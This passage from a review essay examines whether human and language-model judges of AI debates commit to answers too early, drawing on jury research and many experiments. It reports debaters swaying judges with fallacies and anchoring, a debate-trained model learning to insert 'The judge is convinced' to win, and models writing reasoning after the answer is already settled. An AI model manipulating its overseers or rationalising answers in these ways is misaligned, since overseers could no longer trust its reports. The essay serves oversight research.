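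| Turn | What the judge reads | How the judge could commit early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first side retells the events, choosing facts that suit its case but accusing nobody | A story forms around the only account available |
| 2 | The second side retells them with a different emphasis | New facts become details of the first story |
| 3 | The first side accuses Fiona | The first explicit theory of the crime turns a leaning into a choice |
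| 4 | The second side accuses the colonel | The judge looks for flaws in this theory but did not in the other |
| 5 | The first side answers the case against the colonel | A judge who already agrees takes the answer as decisive |
| 6 | The second side answers the case against Fiona | The judge skims |

Participants had to open the turns in order, wait for a countdown on each one and mark it as read. They could look back at earlier turns, but could give a verdict only after the sixth. Like the ban on jurors discussing a case early, these rules keep people from announcing a verdict too soon but not from reaching one. The countdowns totaled 61 to 83 seconds per debate, so somebody who had decided by the third turn could get through the rest quickly.

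### Prior belief, order effect and early commitment

Three things can make a judge's verdict depend on something other than the arguments, and discussions of biased judges often fail to distinguish them. A prior belief is an opinion the judge held before the debate began. An order effect is a difference in verdicts caused by which side spoke first. Early commitment is a leaning that the judge forms during the debate and that later speeches have trouble changing.

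Prior belief, order effects and early commitment each need a separate test. Experimenters can measure prior belief by asking judges for an answer before the debate, and order effects by showing the same speeches in both orders to different judges. To detect early commitment, they would have to ask judges during the debate which side they favor, then compare how judges who favor a side and judges who are neutral rate the next speech, as Carlson and Russo did with affidavits.

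None of these tests can replace another. If 60% of judges blame Fiona whichever side speaks first, there is no order effect, but all of those judges may have decided by the second turn, some because of the heels and some because they never suspect colonels. Forgetting can produce an order effect even if no judge decided early.

### Rhetoric aimed at the judge's weak points

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater could win votes by style. They took one debate about each of four stories and rewrote one side's speeches from the third turn onwards. The rewritten side added a supporting reason, put ordinary facts into technical language, used logical fallacies, or kept returning to one fact from its opening as the standard for judging everything else. That last technique was their version of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever information came first. They wrote two versions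 of each technique for each side of each debate, which made 64 manipulated debates, or 68 with the originals. After they excluded some participants, mostly for reading implausibly fast, 369 remained, each of whom had judged one debate.

The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used the rhetoric and 50% of the time when the second speaker did, and the estimate is half of that gap. In the untouched debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker, more than in either manipulated group. Only 72 people judged an untouched debate, so this could be chance, but it leaves some doubt about whether the rhetoric helped the first speaker.

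Liu and colleagues also filtered the manipulated debates, trying each one on six language models and keeping it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on at least one model, and a random sample of rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. The selected rhetoric may be more relevant to overseeing AI, since a debater that learns from winning would also keep what works.

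The estimated effect of anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but the interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the effect was not statistically significant. The other three effects were not individually significant either, and there was no sign that the four differed. Even a clear anchoring result would have been weak evidence about early commitment. The opening speeches were the same in every version of a story, and the versions differed in how insistently a debater referred back to them. This tests the effect of repeating a theme, which could sway even a judge who had no leaning.

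The 88 people who correctly named the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who saw a manipulated debate. But they identified the culprit correctly no more often than the others, presumably because the manipulating side was telling the truth in half of the debates. People were also poor at noticing manipulation, reporting biased argument in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the untouched ones.

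### Did speaking first help?

Judges named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the unaltered debates, at 75% against 32%. Taken at face value, this is a large order effect, which early commitment would explain well. People were right only about 52% of the time overall, so speaking order would have influenced their verdicts more than actual guilt did.

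The effect of speaking order can't be separated from differences between the stories, because each story was shown in only one order. Liu and colleagues let the true side speak first in two stories and second in the other two, and they argue that this balance removes any confounding. It does stop the true side from speaking first more often overall, but a difference between orders is still also a difference between two pairs of stories. The reported significance (p < .001) was calculated as if the 369 judges were independent, but for this question there are only four cases, one per story. Even if order had no effect, one of the six ways to choose which two stories open with the truth would put the two easiest stories in that group.

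Other figures in the study roughly indicate how hard the stories were. Readers of the mystery website that published them had voted on each suspect after reading the full text, and the six language models had judged the untouched debates.

| Story | True side spoke | Judges who were right | Readers' guilty votes that went to the culprit | Models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
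| Diamond necklace | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

The percentages for judges cover the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The readers' column counts only guilty votes against the two suspects in the debate.

Readers and models did slightly better on the last two stories than on the first two. Readers found the trophy case the easiest of the four, yet people judging the debate about it did no better than chance. These results count against the explanation that the last two stories were simply harder, and in favour of a real advantage for the first speaker.

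Both checks are imperfect, though. The readers had every clue, while the judges had only what two debaters selected, and a debate can make an easy story hard to judge. The models may have their own bias toward one speaking position, and they picked the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts on these four debates. The two stories in which the truth came second also differ from each other by 22 points, as much as the supposed effect of order. An advantage for the first speaker is plausible here but unproved, and running each story in both orders would settle the question.

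If speaking first did give an advantage, forgetting probably did little to offset it, because the debates were short and the earlier turns stayed on the screen. Forgetting may have more effect when jurors favour the side they heard last. Early commitment would still be only one possible cause of the advantage, since people may just read the first speeches more carefully.

The explanations people wrote suggest that judges could also fix on a detail regardless of order. In the necklace debate, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, such as the marks in the carpet, were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those who were wrong had settled on the colonel's pockets, which the second speaker used to accuse him.

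### Simultaneous and sequential debate

A year earlier, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had found an advantage for the second speaker. The study compared simultaneous debates, where both debaters write their speeches for a round before seeing what the other has written for that round, with sequential debates, where the second debater reads the first one's speech before writing.

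In three simultaneous rounds, each debater can answer the opponent's first two speeches. In three sequential rounds, the first debater can still answer only two, but the second can answer all three, and nobody answers the second debater's final speech. A judge who favours the second debater may therefore be responding sensibly to an unanswered objection.

In the experiment, four language models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more often than expected by chance in every pairing but one. Because the questions had no right answers, Carro and colleagues could not tell whether the judge became less accurate. They also could not swap the order of the speeches, because each of the second debater's speeches replied to an earlier one.

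The design may have given the second debater another advantage. Before each sequential debate, the first debater read a description of the judge and then chose which position to defend. The experimenters had written the description to clash with the position that model favoured when asked neutrally. The model often chose the position that suited the description, which left the second debater with the one the first had originally favoured. The actual judge had no such personality and was told to be objective. It also chose the same position in about 86% of repeated sequential debates on the same question, which suggests it had firm views of its own. If those views resembled the other models', the second debater often had the easier side to argue.

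The format Liu and colleagues used falls between the two. Judges read the speeches one after another, but the debaters wrote their accusations independently, and each then answered the other's accusation once. Neither side got an extra reply, so any advantage for whoever came first would come from reading order alone. The second speaker's advantage in sequential debate combines the effects of reading order and the chance to reply, which may partly explain why the two results point in opposite directions. The judges were also people in one case and a model in the other.

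Because of the earlier result, the same research group switched to simultaneous debate and showed each debate in two versions, with the order of the speeches in every round swapped. Across both versions, a judge who always chose the first speaker would be right exactly half the time and would make neither side look stronger on average. Order can still bias individual verdicts, since each judge has to read one side first.

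### Judges who begin with an answer

That later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about prior belief. It collected 507 judgments from people in five conditions, on scientific and technological facts that most people don't know. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The first was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market, and the second was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flight was not viable.

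Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all. They then chose one of the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Among the 92 people in the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in consultancy, the comparison condition in which a single AI system argues for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But confidence rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73, than in debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

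The debate group began well below 50%, so some of its gain may be a return to chance. The individual changes of mind make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong and switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

If people were just guessing again, they would switch answers at the same rate whether their first answer was right or wrong. This nearly happened in consultancy, where the consultant was as likely to argue for the false statement as for the true one. In debate, people mostly switched when their first answer was wrong. The two groups' final scores are weaker evidence because they differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15.

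People's final answers still reflected their prior beliefs. Before the debate, those with the wrong general belief were right about the specific statement 20% of the time, and those with the correct belief 62% of the time. After the debate, the figures were 44% and 70%, so the gap narrowed from 42 percentage points to 26.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) sought judges with stronger beliefs. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific claims, for instance about how well homemade masks work. The judges could question the debaters after each round. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

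Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by only 5 among sceptics, but this difference arose because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy and raised the sceptics'. The two groups also started with almost equal accuracy, at 64% and 62%, so their general views on the pandemic had little to do with whether they got a specific claim right. The study is therefore a less demanding test of whether debate can overcome a prior belief than it looks.

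In debate, judges whose first answers were wrong corrected fewer of their errors when they were more confident. They corrected 62% when unsure, half when moderately confident, and a third when strongly confident. Judges formed these opinions before either debater had written anything, so the pattern concerns prior belief and doesn't show whether a leaning formed after the second speech would be equally hard to change.

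### Could recording a first answer strengthen it?

Both studies measured prior belief by having people commit to an answer before the debate, which could affect how they read it. Someone who has chosen a statement and rated it 80 out of 100 may read the debate looking for reasons to keep that choice. If so, the studies understate how much debate helps people who have not answered first. Answering first could also make people curious and more attentive, in which case the studies overstate how much debate helps.

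People can still change their answer after recording it. A quarter of those in the basic debate condition did, as did over 40% of those in consultancy, and Rahman and colleagues found similar rates. But neither study can show how many would have reached a different final answer if nobody had asked for a first one, because every human condition recorded a first answer. Among mock jurors, Engel and colleagues found that stating a leaning halfway through the evidence did not harden it, though that leaning came from the evidence rather than from prior beliefs.

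Another condition in the 2026 study comes close to testing whether recording a first answer makes people judge a debate less accurately. Its 89 participants gave a first answer and read the debate on it as usual, but the final question was about a different aspect of the same topic. After the debate on supersonic policy, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants had no recorded answer to defend on that question, and 58.4% got it right, compared with 57.6% in the basic condition. If a recorded answer were a serious obstacle, not having one should have helped this group, but the debate had not covered its question, which should have hurt it, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The comparison also has a margin of error of about 14 points.

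A proper test could simply have a randomly chosen half of the judges skip the first question. Because the split is random, the other half's first answers would show roughly where everybody started. Detecting a ten-point difference in final accuracy with reasonable certainty would take nearly 400 people in each group, four times as many as in the basic debate condition.

### Language models as judges

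Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used language models as judges. Most of the larger models already answered correctly without any special instructions.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

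Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it brings information the judge lacks, and these judges already had most of the relevant information. Gemma's loss was the opposite of early commitment, because it began with the right answer nearly three-quarters of the time and the debates led it to abandon many of those answers.

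The researchers also wrote beliefs into the models' instructions to imitate a judge with a mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it when given a false general belief, while with a true belief it went from 91% to 93%. The same debates moved it further toward whichever belief it had been assigned. This looks like predecisional distortion, but the model may just have been following its instructions, which also told it to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view only for sufficiently strong reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instructions, improved from 4% to 20% when its assigned belief was false.

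Assigning beliefs to the model worked better in the COVID-19 study. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the debates correctly with no persona, about as well as people did, and 77 to 79% with a persona that copied a participant's background and opinions. Rahman and colleagues' personas described a whole person, while Carro and colleagues assigned a stance on the topic under debate, which probably made the model less able to change its position.

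### Several judges instead of one

Courts rely on juries partly because the other jurors may change one person's hasty view. The 2026 study tested two ways of combining judges' views, voting and deliberation. To test voting, the researchers afterward sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

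These were the best results for people in the study, but voting may not have improved any individual's judgment. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 65% of the time. Majority voting makes results worse when most judges are wrong or when they share the same mistake.

Giving confident judges more weight helps only if they are more likely to be right. Confident judges were more accurate in the pooled debate and deliberation data, where 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those in which the judge reported a confidence of at least 75. But in the detective debates, higher confidence did not go with higher accuracy, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A judge who committed early to the wrong suspect could well be among them.

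Deliberation after the debate did not improve accuracy. People who had read the whole debate discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes, and they were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. No group talked between rounds, so the experiment did not test an equivalent of the mid-trial discussion that Arizona allows.

Among models, deliberation led to conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the other judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, outnumbered judges changed their answers 54% of the time and the others 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Outnumbered judges were somewhat more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, though those who were right had been more confident than those who were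 wrong.

Panels of seven did better when the judges were drawn from a pool of five models and each given its own persona. Deliberation raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 51% to 48%. Since the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, it is unclear which made the difference. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so they can't say whether counting the same judges' votes would have done as well as discussion.

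## Experiments on language models that settle on an answer too early

A language model writes its output a word or part of a word at a time, and its input at each step includes everything it has written so far. If a model judging a debate writes "the first side looks stronger" after two speeches, that sentence is still in its input when it reads the later speeches, and may lead it to keep favoring the first side.

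By the second week of a trial, a juror has forgotten much of the testimony but still has the impression it left. A model can reread every word of the first speech, so it should be less likely to rely on an outdated impression. But in the invented case of three items for each side, forgetting partly offset the juror's distortion of new evidence. A model that distorted new evidence in the same way would lack that offset because it would have the complete transcript.

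One advantage of experimenting on models rather than jurors is that researchers can delete a model's first answer and run the rest of the conversation again. The problem of settling too early is also more limited when a model reads a whole debate at once and answers only at the end, because its input contains no earlier verdict.

### Answers given before the question is complete

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces. One was an arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting and wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts, at most one per message. The model replies to each message. The experiment covered fifteen models, including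 GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and six kinds of task, such as programming and querying databases.

Splitting the instructions across several messages cut the models' performance by an average of 39%. When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop.

Premature answers seem to account for part of the loss. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when they first proposed a full solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think that models fill in missing details with assumptions, then keep those assumptions after the user supplies the actual details. Successive solutions also grew longer, as if the models were patching their first attempt. But the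 timing wasn't randomized, and the problems that models answer early may also be the hardest to solve when the details arrive in pieces.

In a smaller test that helps narrow down the cause, the simulated user ended the split conversation by repeating every piece in one message, so the model had all the information the list would have given it.

| | List in one message | Split | Split, then everything repeated |
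|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

The models still scored 14 and 18 points lower than they did with the list. Something in the earlier conversation must have lowered their scores, and the models' own replies were the main thing it contained that the list did not.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the result to a misunderstanding between user and model. Someone who asks how long Jay will take appears to want a number, so the model gives one. If they are right, the result applies less to debate, because a judge can be told at the start that more speeches are coming. Laban and colleagues deliberately gave their models no such warning.

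Training can also reduce the problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for holding back when they lack information. The method raised performance on split tasks from 62.6% to 75.1%. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to imitate their own single-message answers, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

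### Taking out the model's own words

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations from the same six kinds of task, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

Of their five models, the two recent ones lost less than the others when the instructions came in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for GPT-4o, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22 for Qwen3-14B. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's own retest of models from GPT-5 onward also found a smaller average drop, 33% instead of 39%.

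Blanking out the replies raised the average score only from 55.0 to 57.7, but it had large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers would have changed on any second attempt. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, however, blanking the replies beat a plain rerun by 36 points. Those 40 were drawn from conversations that had gone wrong, so the size of the gain isn't typical.

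The effect depended on the task. Blanking helped by 22 points when the model had to call software functions and hurt by 13 when it had to write a program, presumably because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. It also made DeepSeek 15 points worse overall. A model's earlier text can therefore help it as well as commit it to an answer too early. The first reply was not especially harmful. When Li and colleagues blanked one reply at a time, the reply's position in the conversation was a poor predictor of whether removing it would help.

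### Keeping an answer and giving way to criticism

In a debate, new material comes from someone arguing for a side, so it matters how a model treats advice that contradicts its first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave each model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. In half of the trials, the researchers hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx".

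| How often Gemma 3 12B changed its answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Contrary advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds, first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The model was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer. If the advice was blank, it never changed its answer, and its confidence rose even though it had received no new information. The effect vanished when the researchers said that the answer had come from a different model, so the model was not simply deferring to whatever answer appeared in its input. On a very easy task, judging which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. The model rejected the wrong answer about three-quarters of the time, so it was not copying blindly either.

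The same model gave too much weight to contradiction. Kumaran and colleagues found that when its first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule requires, while supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much. For example, if a model is 80% confident in its answer and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.6 times as large would leave it at about 36%, and the model would change its answer.

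Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance, its criticism led the model to switch answers more often than not, unless the model's confidence was above 77%.

Yielding in this way is the opposite of predecisional distortion. The extra confidence from seeing an earlier answer is closer to early commitment, but it arises before any new evidence and involves no misreading. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their models showed no confirmation bias under these conditions. However, they could not properly test for it when the first answer was visible, because the models' confidence was already so high that supporting advice could barely raise it. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see. All of these models are now old, and a one-line tip about a latitude is very different from a reasoned speech.

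### Revising a belief as evidence arrives

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave models a series of facts and asked after each one whether a conclusion still held. The facts were about made-up things with names like Kitylu, so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. Some conversations involved general rules with exceptions, and others involved properties inherited through a hierarchy of categories. They measured bias by how much more often a model answered correctly when a new fact supported its previous "yes" than when the fact overturned it.

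| Model | Gap with rules and exceptions | Gap with categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

GPT-5.1 withdrew a "yes" about rules in only 3.5% of the cases where it should have. The older Llama-3.1-70B did less badly, so newer models were not reliably better. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering almost removed the gap, but GPT-5-mini also reasons and did poorly with exceptions.

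These figures look like early commitment, but the comparison has no baseline like the one in Carlson and Russo's method. A model that can't handle exceptions would also answer "yes", whether or not it had done so before. Giving other copies of the model all the facts at once, with no previous answer, would distinguish the two explanations.

On each turn, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models a second question, whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. The answers are further evidence against distortion. GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of the weakening facts as weakening, yet revised its conclusion in only 20% of those cases. When the researchers asked about the effect of the fact first, several models judged it much less accurately, with Gemma-4-31B falling from 97% to 26%. That could be distortion, or the models may have needed to work out the conclusion before they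 could say what had changed.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for entrenchment without needing to know the right answers. Someone who weighs evidence properly can't predict which way their own belief will move, because if they expected it to rise, they should raise it now. So across many questions, a high starting belief should not predict a further rise. The researchers had a separate model rate how strongly the text favoured a conclusion at each step of the reasoning. They treated this rating as the current belief and measured how far it predicted the next change.

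In 51 of 54 tests in which a model reasoned alone, its beliefs tended towards entrenchment, with higher starting beliefs rising more than lower ones. The six models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and the questions covered forecasts, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. On contested opinions the average entrenchment score was 0.10, meaning that a belief starting at 80% rose by three points more per step than one starting at 50%. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall. When a model debated a copy of itself, the pattern disappeared in forecasting but mostly persisted on the other two kinds of question.

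This resembles predecisional distortion more closely than anything in Kumaran's experiment, because the model's leaning predicts the direction of its next step. But the model received no new evidence from outside, and the score would be the same if its view were already firm and only appeared gradually.

In other tests, models revise their estimates too much. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that the larger ones' estimates of a coin's bias sometimes became too extreme as they saw a series of flips. In a simulated social dispute, models that took part in the conversation favoured the user more than models that only read the same evidence.

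How far a model moves in response to evidence is a poor measure of open-mindedness by itself. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence moved Claude Opus 5 the least towards the truth and Qwen3, without extended reasoning, the most. If both had started at 50%, their average shifts would have taken Opus to about 58% and Qwen3 to about 73%. Opus may have given the evidence too little weight, or less of the evidence may have been new to it.

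### The order in which a model judge meets the evidence

*CLIMB* (2026) gives an example of primacy. GPT-5.6 held simulated consultations with patients who had two equally severe conditions. It found the condition whose signs came up first about twice as often as the other, despite instructions not to stop at one diagnosis.

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), model judges also changed their decisions when the same evidence arrived in a different order. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most consistent. The estimates in *Elicitation Matters* (2026) also changed when the same observations came in a different order.

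Making a judge write down the evidence before it decides can worsen its judgments. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of answers in 24,000 judgments. In one condition, the judge first wrote down the relevant evidence, then chose a winner from that record alone. Judges in this condition agreed with human preferences 4 to 6 points less often than judges that listed the evidence and decided in a single step. Their choices also depended more on which answer came first, with inconsistency rising by 8 to 10 points. A juror who had to decide from notes, without remembering the witnesses, would be in a similar position.

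Some supposed parallels between models and jurors are weaker. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that models playing jurors gave the same decision with and without a defendant's statement in about 70 to 80% of cases. The paper compares this to a claim that around 80% of real jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks, but the questionnaires from Arizona and the four cities contradict that claim. The models' decisions may also have stayed the same because a statement of regret has little bearing on guilt.

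### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always show when the model settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with the models' internal activity. On easy factual questions, they could read the final answer from the internal activity long before the text revealed it. On hard questions that took several steps, the written reasoning was more often genuine, and when the text changed course, the internal activity usually shifted too.

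*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's answer could be predicted from an internal signal before any reasoning appeared. When that signal was altered, the model changed its answer, and it sometimes supported the new one with invented facts or with true facts that didn't lead to it.

However, detecting an answer before a model writes it does not always mean that the model has already decided on it. In the main experiments of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), detection of the final answer was no better than chance sixteen word-pieces before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and 86% accurate one word-piece before. The signal may only have shown which word was coming next. In another of the paper's settings, the signal did reflect the final answer.

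Models seem to settle later when they act step by step in a simulated world. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a model's preferred action switched six times on average before it stopped changing, around the middle of the model's reasoning. After that point, the reasoning contained far more checking and much less description of the situation.

In all of these experiments the model received its evidence before it began to reason, so even when it settled on an answer halfway through its reasoning, it had already seen the evidence. The results are still relevant to debate, because a model judge that explains its view after every speech may have chosen the view before it wrote the explanation. That explanation is then part of the judge's input when the next speech arrives, where it appears to support the view.

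## Which jury procedures could help judges of AI debate

Researchers have built rough versions of most of the jury procedures into AI debates, but they measured accuracy, not whether judges decided too early. The case for using these procedures to keep debate judges from deciding too early therefore rests on research with jurors. That research applies only if whatever made a procedure work in court is also present when a judge reads a debate on a screen.

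*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how debate judges go wrong. The researchers had 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, argue over science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotations, and chose when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of consultancies. The researchers then tagged each wrong judgment (24 in total, inferred from their percentages) with one or more errors.

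| What went wrong | Debates (of 24) | Procedure that might help |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to use important evidence | 11 | Questions |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 9 | Notes |
| The dishonest debater played on a false intuition | 7 | Discussion with other judges |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 | Preliminary instructions or a minimum length |
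| The judge misread the question | 4 | Preliminary instructions |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 2 | A minimum length |

The last column is a hypothesis. Judges who got the answer right presumably made some of the same mistakes, so the counts don't show how many errors a procedure would prevent.

### Notes: a record of claims

A human judge's equivalent of a trial-ordered notebook is a table with one row per claim and columns for who made it, what evidence they gave and how the other side answered. The judge fills it in after each speech. It has no column for a score or a provisional verdict, because a judge who writes one down may start defending it.

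The best-supported benefit of notes for jurors is better memory, but this would help debate judges little because they can scroll back to any speech. To be useful to them, notes would have to help in another way, such as by prompting a judge who sees an empty box under one side's name to look for that side's answer. Nobody has demonstrated that benefit, even in jurors. One mock-jury result is somewhat encouraging. Jurors who took notes told four plaintiffs' claims apart better than jurors who were only given a transcript, so having the full text did not help as much as taking notes. Whether the same is true of debate judges is untested.

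Michael and colleagues gave their judges a partial record of this kind, a panel beside the debate that listed every quotation either side had used, in the order of the original story. The panel could matter because mock jurors favour the side whose evidence is presented in story order, and it put both sides' evidence in that order, in one list. But every judge had the panel, so its effect is unknown.

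A model judge can keep its own record of a debate. In *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a model analysed a debate speech by speech, stored each analysis and picked a winner only at the end. On 22 four-team debates from university championships, it named a winning team 51.5% of the time. A version that used the raw text of earlier speeches instead of the stored analyses did so 36.4% of the time.

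The comparison overstates the benefit of the notes, because the version without them failed to finish a third of its runs. The debates were probably too long for the model, which could take in only about 16,000 tokens (word-pieces). It was right in about 55% of the runs it finished. Most of the debates had two winning teams, so random guessing would have scored 43%. The notes helped an old model get through a long text, which current models can mostly do without help.

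Replacing the debate with a record can also make judgments worse. Singh's model judges did worse, and their decisions depended more on the order of the answers, when they had to decide from their own list of evidence alone. A model judge should therefore keep the transcript as well as the record. Having a second model write the record might also help, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a model stopped favoring an earlier answer when told that another model had given it. Nobody has tried this with records of a debate.

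A debater who knows about the record can try to fill it with weak claims. Many weak claims take up more rows than a few good ones, and each one the opponent leaves unanswered looks like a point won. Word limits and merging claims that rest on the same evidence both reduce this problem. The record should also leave out anything a debater writes about the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained to win over a judge learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". A careless record-keeper could copy such a remark into the record, where it would look like the judge's own conclusion.

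### Questions from the judge

Asking questions lets jurors fill gaps in the testimony instead of guessing. A debate judge can ask more freely than a juror, because no rule of evidence excludes the answer and the debaters can reply at once. In the 11 debates where the honest side failed to use important evidence, a good question might have brought it out.

The direct evidence for letting judges ask questions is disappointing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared finished debates with interactive ones, in which the judge could write to the debaters after each round. The debaters were language models arguing about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't see. Human judges were exactly as accurate in both formats. Model judges were less accurate when a model asked the questions. This surprised Khan and colleagues,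 who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Human judges made 953 judgments across all conditions in the test phase, so the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

Later researchers have not settled whether letting judges ask questions helps. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, left questions out because of Khan's result. Rahman and colleagues let every judge ask questions, so we can't tell from their results how much the questions contributed to the judges' improvement. The same is true of the 84% judge accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported.

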